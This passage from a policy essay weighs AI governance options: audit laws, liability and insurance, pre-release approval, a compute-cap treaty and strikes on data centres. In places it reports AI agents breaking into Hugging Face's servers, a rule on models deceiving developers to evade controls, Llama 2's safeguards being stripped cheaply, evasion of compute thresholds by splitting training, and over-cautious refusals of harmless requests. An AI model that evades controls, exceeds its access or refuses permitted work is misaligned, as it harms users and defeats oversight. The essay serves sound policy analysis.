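| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way | The same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Optional | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, then assess and reduce the risks | Compulsory | None |
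| Federal order | Companies that choose to take part | Give the government access to models before release | Government tests | None |

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in about eight minutes. A developer will obey such a law mainly because breaking it would hurt its reputation or help someone suing it. The federal order has no penalty because participation is voluntary.

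Legislators have repeatedly backed away from compulsory audits. They added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and they dropped another from the RAISE Act because of fierce opposition, as CSIS reports. Illinois kept its audit requirement. No newer bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

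### Would disclosure have stopped the July attack?

Disclosure might have helped a little before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor might have told OpenAI's leaders what one of their teams had seen on the agents' message board in May. But an annual audit would probably have come too early or too late, because the break-in happened only about six weeks after the first sighting.

The reporting rules fit the incident poorly. CSIS finds that American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and the July attack fell far below both thresholds. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this rule covered the incident or that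 it didn't. A lower threshold would create more paperwork but catch more early warnings, which seems a good trade when those warnings are the main thing a regulator hopes to learn.

Even a detailed report may leave out information that outsiders need. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving, and Anthropic then cut from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Companies have good reason to make such cuts, because a full account could help rivals and thieves, but readers then have to take the evaluator's conclusion largely on trust.

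The federal order could have been much stronger. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos after the model had reportedly found thousands of software flaws. This led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models with serious security implications might have to be "proven safe" first. The final order provided only for voluntary access. By then CAISI had agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

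Anthropic's customers suddenly lost Fable 5 in the same month, even though officials had no legal power to block models. Frightened officials who have no measured way to stop a model may use a blunt one. A narrow emergency power with a quick hearing might do less harm than having no formal power.

Anthropic proposed something like this in a 37-page draft bill that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That threshold would spare nearly all lawful users, but it would not have covered the July attack, whose danger nobody outside OpenAI knew about until it was over. The draft would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that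 federal law should set a minimum that states should mostly be free to exceed.

### How liability changes the incentive

Liability law does not have to tell developers which precautions to take. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that *tort law* lets injured people claim compensation, and that the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent the harm.

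Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $500 million a year would halve that chance. If nobody could sue, the precaution would just be an expense. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the precaution would save it $1 billion a year on average in damages, so the developer would buy it without an official having to forbid anything.

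Liability gives a developer less incentive to take precautions once the possible damage exceeds what it can pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A developer with that much money, and little else of value left after a disaster, would weigh the cost of a precaution against the possible loss of its $132 billion and ignore any damage beyond that.

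| Damage from the accident | Average yearly benefit to everyone of halving the risk | Average yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 billion |

With $1 trillion at stake, this developer would refuse a precaution that cost $4 billion a year, even if it were worth $10 billion a year to society. Lawyers and economists call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. A start-up with $1 billion would be judgment-proof against much smaller accidents, so liability deters least when a small, poorly funded company can do a lot of damage.

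Insurance can close part of the gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 trillion would charge the more careful developer about $10 billion a year less, and would send its own inspectors to check that care. But this works only if the insurer can pay, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A government that required cover nobody sells would in effect be imposing a ban, while requiring only what insurers offer would leave victims to bear the largest losses.

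The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and, as later amended, requires all of them to contribute if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that insurance. The act also caps their total liability. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to watch its rivals, but a cap would again leave the public to bear any losses above it.

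A developer also pays only if someone can trace the harm and prove the claim. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents, and an outsider might have taken far longer. LawAI adds that victims suffer the harm first and must then seek compensation through slow, uncertain proceedings that many can't afford. People with small losses may never sue, even if there are millions of them.

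The standard of fault matters too. Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, and he doesn't think complying with an AI law should protect them. Judges will have trouble deciding what care is reasonable in a field without agreed methods. Published safety frameworks could help, because a victim could show that the developer had broken its own rules, but developers might then write vaguer rules. *Strict liability*, under which the developer pays however careful it was, removes the need to decide what care is reasonable but gives careful companies less protection.

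LawAI warns that unclear liability rules could make models so cautious that they avoid complex or sensitive subjects, which would make them less useful for teaching and research. A company may have its model refuse a nurse's question about drug overdoses because answering earns almost nothing and a lawsuit could cost millions. The harm from such refusals would be hard to measure, but for most users it would be much smaller than the harm of losing the model altogether.

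### Is existing law enough?

In an opinion piece for the conservative site Townhall, Raus argues that lawmakers should judge AI by what it does rather than how intelligent it is. If an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network, steals intellectual property or violates privacy, he wants the government to enforce existing laws and amend them narrowly where they don't fit. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would stop American models from improving, including those that defend against cyberattacks, while Chinese companies kept improving theirs.

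This approach puts almost no burden on lawful users, and it works well when a person uses AI to commit a crime. Fraud law, for example, still applies to someone who writes fraudulent letters with a chatbot. The approach also avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, since prosecutors only have to prove the crime.

Raus cites the July attack, but it is a harder case. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain access to a computer without permission. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and a court cannot imprison an agent. A prosecutor might therefore have nobody to charge, even though the same act would clearly be a crime if a human had done it. Raus's remedy could fill this gap if legislators made developers legally responsible for break-ins by their agents. Such a rule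 would have little effect on careful developers.

The larger objection to liability is that damages cannot repair some harms, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen. LawAI notes that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, and may be essential when harm happens too fast for a legal remedy to arrive in time.

Defenders of existing law can reply that its main purpose is to deter. Criminal law also punishes drunk drivers who reach home safely and conspirators whose plot fails, so a rule about conduct can apply before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers could punish reckless testing of dangerous agents in the same way, without limiting how capable a model may be. LawAI acknowledges that preventive rules require someone to predict the harm and can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses.

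The reply works for harms caused by a person who has something to lose, but it is weaker for a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe. In the numerical example, a developer that put the chance of an accident at 0.02% instead of 2% would value halving that risk at only $10 million and would skip the $500 million precaution, however severe the law. A licence at least replaces the developer's estimate with an official's, though officials can be wrong too. Amodei concludes that AI needs regulation as well as liability, and thezvi agrees that liability alone is not enough.

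### When the milder measures are enough

The case for relying on audits and liability is strongest for people who think the worst plausible accident would cost tens of billions of dollars and that smaller failures will come first. A developer or its insurer could then pay for the damage, and other developers could learn from each failure, especially if the law required them to report even minor ones. People who believe this could accept the July attack as a warning, despite the damage it did, and ask for better sandboxes, wider duties to report and clear responsibility for what agents do. In their view, a ban would impose a large loss on users for little extra safety.

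People who expect a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer without ending civilisation need more than liability. Compulsory insurance might be enough if insurers could cover the loss. If they couldn't, the government would need the power to stop a model before it did the damage, and an independent audit would be useful mainly as evidence for deciding whether to do so.

No insurer could cover the loss from human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the total loss is $8 quadrillion. A yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000 then has an expected loss of $800 billion, but a developer that can lose at most $132 billion would pay only about $13 million a year to remove it. If the risk is one in a billion, the expected loss falls to $8 million, and liability would handle the risk as well as any other policy. People who reject such calculations because nobody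 can measure the odds still have to decide whether anyone would have time to learn from the first serious failure.

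## How do the harms compare side by side?

An audit takes up a developer's time and money, while a missile strike on its data centre can kill technicians and start a war. The table compares five measures: a company's own pledge, an audit law like the one in Illinois, government approval before release, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty combining a compute cap with a ban on superintelligence, and an air strike on a foreign data centre. Entries marked "J" are judgements. The others rest on past cases, legal texts or published estimates.

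| | Voluntary pledge | Audit law | Pre-release approval | Compute cap and ban | Military strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to developers | Two weeks to four months of delay so far | Fees and paperwork, but no official can block a model | Lost sales during the wait; a refusal can waste a whole training run (J) | No new frontier models and far less research | Destroyed computers, dead or injured staff (J) |
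| Harm to users | Later access to new models; old ones stay on sale | Almost none (J) | Later access, and sudden loss if officials withdraw a model, as with Fable 5 | Old models remain; better ones may be decades away | Sudden loss of every service on the same computers (J) |
| Harm to third parties | Exposure to the company's mistakes, as at Hugging Face | The same exposure, with some warning (J) | Exposure to models in internal use, as at Hugging Face | Later medicines (J); inspectors may see private data | Civilian deaths if war follows (J) |
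| Reversibility | The company can end it at any time | A legislature can repeal it | Officials can change a decision, but lost customers may not return | Changes need American and Chinese consent | Nobody can undo deaths |
| Leakage | High: rivals need not follow | Low: the burden is too light to drive work abroad (J) | Moderate: developers can leave a market (J) | Low if nearly all states join (J); if only the US stops, a rival catches up in about six months | High: work moves to secret sites (J) |
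| Cost of error if the risk is small | A few months of progress | Wasted fees (J) | Months of delay for each model (J) | Decades of lost benefits (J) | People killed for nothing (J) |
| Cost of error if the risk is large | The company may drop the pledge, as Anthropic did in 2026 | Warnings that nobody has to act on | A disaster before release (J) | A secret project may still succeed | One to five years of delay, then a hostile rival (J) |

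The evidence is thinnest for the two harshest measures. No government has imposed a worldwide compute cap, and the closest precedents for strikes on AI projects are attacks on nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so the sabotage had not ended Iran's programme.

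Strict measures will have been a costly mistake if the danger turns out to be small, and mild measures will have been the mistake if it is large. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and that a ban could prevent both. It argues instead for government standards with procedures that keep costs low for developers. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that tests before release and export controls are far from enough, because a superintelligence would pursue its own goals with no human in control.

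### An illustration with expected deaths

Suppose that a strike on a rival's data centres has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 50 million people. The numbers in this illustration are invented. The expected number of deaths is 5% of 50 million, or 2.5 million, about 0.03% of humanity. If the only alternative is to do nothing while AI threatens to kill everyone, the strike seems justified once it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will think almost any strike is justified.

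But a government usually has options besides striking and doing nothing. Suppose a treaty and the strike would each cut the risk by five points. The strike would then add no safety over the treaty and would kill 2.5 million people on average. It would be the better choice only if it cut the risk by more than 5.03 points, which is 0.03 more than the treaty does. The necessity step of a proportionality test relies on the same comparison between a measure and its alternatives.

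In this version, the treaty does no harm. If it delayed treatments that would have saved 2.5 million people, it would do as much harm as the strike, unless the strike also delayed those treatments, which it probably would.

A supporter of the strike might reply that the treaty may never be signed. If the chance of signing is one in five, the treaty's expected reduction in extinction risk is only one percentage point, four less than the strike's. But a government could negotiate first and keep the strike in reserve. Talks with a one-in-five chance of making the strike unnecessary would save 500,000 lives on average, or about 0.006% of humanity. By this arithmetic, the government should attack at once if a year of talks would add more than 0.006 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so the government would have to guess.

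Changing the invented numbers changes the answer just as easily.

| Chance of war | Deaths in the war | Expected deaths | Extra cut in risk the strike needs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 million | 0.5 million | 0.006 |
| 5% | 50 million | 2.5 million | 0.03 |
| 20% | 50 million | 10 million | 0.13 |
| 5% | 2 billion | 100 million | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2 billion | 400 million | 5 |

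The requirement in the last row is 800 times that in the first, and a reasonable person could defend either. Estimates of the danger from AI vary at least as much. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Jerry Kaplan considers that chance negligible.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts become unknowable when they extend more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. If each step has a 60% chance, it is 8%. Few people could say which figure better describes their own beliefs.

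Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds of nuclear extinction by the end of the century at "three to one against survival". Taken literally, that is a 75% risk, and any measure that cut it by one percentage point would have seemed to justify killing about 32 million of the 3.2 billion people then alive. Humanity's survival doesn't prove Russell wrong, since events with a one-in-four chance often happen. But nobody had a record of nuclear wars to calculate the odds from, and a government that killed millions because of his figure would have committed a monstrous crime.

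### Surveillance of computing

Counts of deaths and lost sales do not include harm to the people whom inspectors would have to monitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* supports some controls on large-scale computing but warns that monitoring could expose people's private lives, because they now do so much through computers, and could leak trade secrets to rivals.

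The size of this harm depends on the threshold. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres. When the 2024 paper appeared, enough cloud computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million. A rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying that much would not have affected ordinary people or university laboratories.

The draft treaty covers training runs as small as 10^22 operations, and the training data that officials could examine might include medical or bank records. The draft would require logs of officials' access and forbid inspectors to take data away, but the technical body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China. A Brazilian hospital that trained a model on its patients' records would therefore have to trust both governments with what the body learned.

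Officials would also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and about a million work for the most relevant chip companies. A small change in the definition of a sensitive job could add hundreds of thousands of people to those being tracked.

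Supporters often compare AI chips with uranium, which inspectors have monitored for decades. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors have to look at what the users are doing. The specialist spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while leaving other users their privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

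*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is more hopeful, suggesting that new hardware and software might one day let a regulator confirm that a computation obeys the rules without learning anything else about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* accepts that such methods can help but holds that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

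Technical progress may make the conflict worse. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation (2024)* notes that identity checks spare small users only as long as dangerous work needs a lot of computing in one place. If developers learn to train large models on many scattered machines, regulators will have to check small users too or miss some large training runs.

### Concentration of power

Any authority that can forbid computing has power over science, business and government. A licensing agency would share that power with the few companies that hold licences, and the companies may capture the agency.

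Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China would hold the power. Other members could suggest amendments, but these would take effect once the council's members agreed. The council would settle disputes about violations. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits for 30 days without a vote. The draft would also allow devices that let the council switch off chips remotely. Anyone who stole control of these devices could shut down hospitals as well as AI laboratories.

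Scher and colleagues reply that liberty would be at greater risk without the agreement, and that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A cap can also spread power, since it holds back the richest developers and leaves smaller ones free to work below it. This point is weaker for the draft treaty, because its limits on small clusters would push some owners into large companies' data centres.

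### Could strict controls cause a lasting catastrophe?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that the harm of a slowdown depends on how governments impose it. Advocates of a slowdown often weigh a large risk of extinction against a delay that hardly matters over the life of the universe. But to control the world's chips, an authority would need severe powers over a vital resource. Its leaders might use those powers to stay in office permanently, especially while democracy is already weakening in many countries. The resulting dictatorship might cause enough suffering to be worse than extinction.

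*AI pause will likely backfire* gives two separate arguments for a similar conclusion. It argues that governments probably can't establish an effective global pause, and that if they could, the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. The two dangers are less likely to occur together, because an authority too weak to catch a secret data centre is probably too weak to rule the world. But those powers could still help a dictator within one country.

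Suppose strict controls cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by two. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the controls reduce the combined risk by three points. If dictatorship is three times as bad, they do more harm than good. Nobody has measured these probabilities either. The essay argues that the danger from the controls is probably much greater than the danger they would prevent, while Scher and colleagues think the opposite.

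One reply is that the draft treaty divides power between two rival governments that can veto each other's plans, which would make it hard for either to use the council to dominate the world. But the treaty would have no end date, and relaxing it would need both governments' consent. If one of them found the controls useful for watching its own citizens, it could keep the system in force long after the danger had passed. A country that left would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The argument about lasting catastrophe is therefore a serious objection to the draft as written. It has little force against audit laws or a 90-day wait, and the essay's author accepts some export controls and identity checks.

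### A lead for states that don't comply

A restriction can increase total risk if the work moves to a less careful country. Suppose a ban stops 100 equally risky projects, 30 of them restart abroad, and each is twice as risky there. The ban removes 100 units of risk and creates 60. If 50 projects restart, the gain disappears, and if more do, total risk rises.

A state outside the rules may also gain an economic or military lead. To prevent this, the draft treaty would deny such states AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti similarly wants any American ban to come with an international policy to deter development elsewhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

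The harm from cutting off chips is delayed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that denying China American chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. That would be very hard, but if China succeeded, the United States would lose much of its ability to enforce any later agreement through chips.

Developers can also evade a compute threshold without moving work abroad, by splitting up training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could theoretically disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 jobs of 10^22. If each job ran at a different cloud company, no company would see the full training run. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, though it's unclear whether models trained this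 way can keep up with the best ones.

### Unequal effects on poorer countries

Poorer countries would have little say in most of these measures. According to *LLM Harms (2025)*, Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, while large American cloud companies control 60% of the high-end supply. African researchers often depend on irregular grants of computing time. A compute cap would affect them little at first, because they couldn't afford a training run near the limit. A ban on publishing weights would probably hurt African researchers more than Americans, since a university that can't train its own model can still adapt a free one.

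Members of the draft treaty could normally buy chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment. A poorer member would therefore need both governments' permission to compete in chipmaking. A country that declined to join would lose access to new chips, even if it had no interest in superintelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that countries that import chips will resist remote switches for a related reason: a foreign government could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

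Delay has unequal effects too. A reliable diagnostic program would probably do more good where there are few doctors, so people there would lose more by waiting for it. But hospitals and banks in poor countries probably have weaker defenses against AI-assisted attacks. People in those countries would also share the risk of extinction without having chosen it or earned anything from the companies that created the risk.

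### Design choices that reduce the harm

Narrow restrictions protect the most people from surveillance and lost services. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends excluding consumer hardware from compute controls and using the controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate. Miotti's group has drafted a bill that would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue.

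However, narrow rules miss some dangers. Researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200, far below any compute threshold. A rule aimed at harmful content instead of compute can also block harmless requests. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Expiry dates guard against permanent control and limit the harm from restrictions that prove unnecessary. The draft treaty provides only for a review conference every three years. If the treaty instead expired unless both governments renewed it, either could end the controls by declining to renew, and supporters would have to make the case for them again. However, a rival could prepare for the end date, and a long pause would build up a hardware overhang. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* estimates that chips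 would offer 16 times the performance per dollar after ten years.

A right of appeal helps developers and researchers whom officials treat unfairly. Under the draft treaty, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or change which work is forbidden, but the draft gives them no independent court. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. A judge could hear an appeal after an emergency order took effect, so that a dangerous model would not keep running in the meantime.

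Exemptions matter most to patients and other users with an urgent need. The draft treaty would let officials presume approval for classes of medium-sized training runs, such as medical ones. This would give a hospital more certainty than applying separately for each run, but it would also give developers a reason to describe general-purpose work as medical.

Compensation can reduce the losses of developers and chip owners, and so reduce their temptation to cheat. The US Constitution already requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, buying all of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would cost roughly $630 billion. Compensation under the draft treaty would cost far less, because most owners would keep their chips and need payment only for moving them or leaving them idle. Payments for property would do little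 for researchers in poorer countries, who own few assets that a court would compensate. Governments could instead give them computing time in the monitored data centres.
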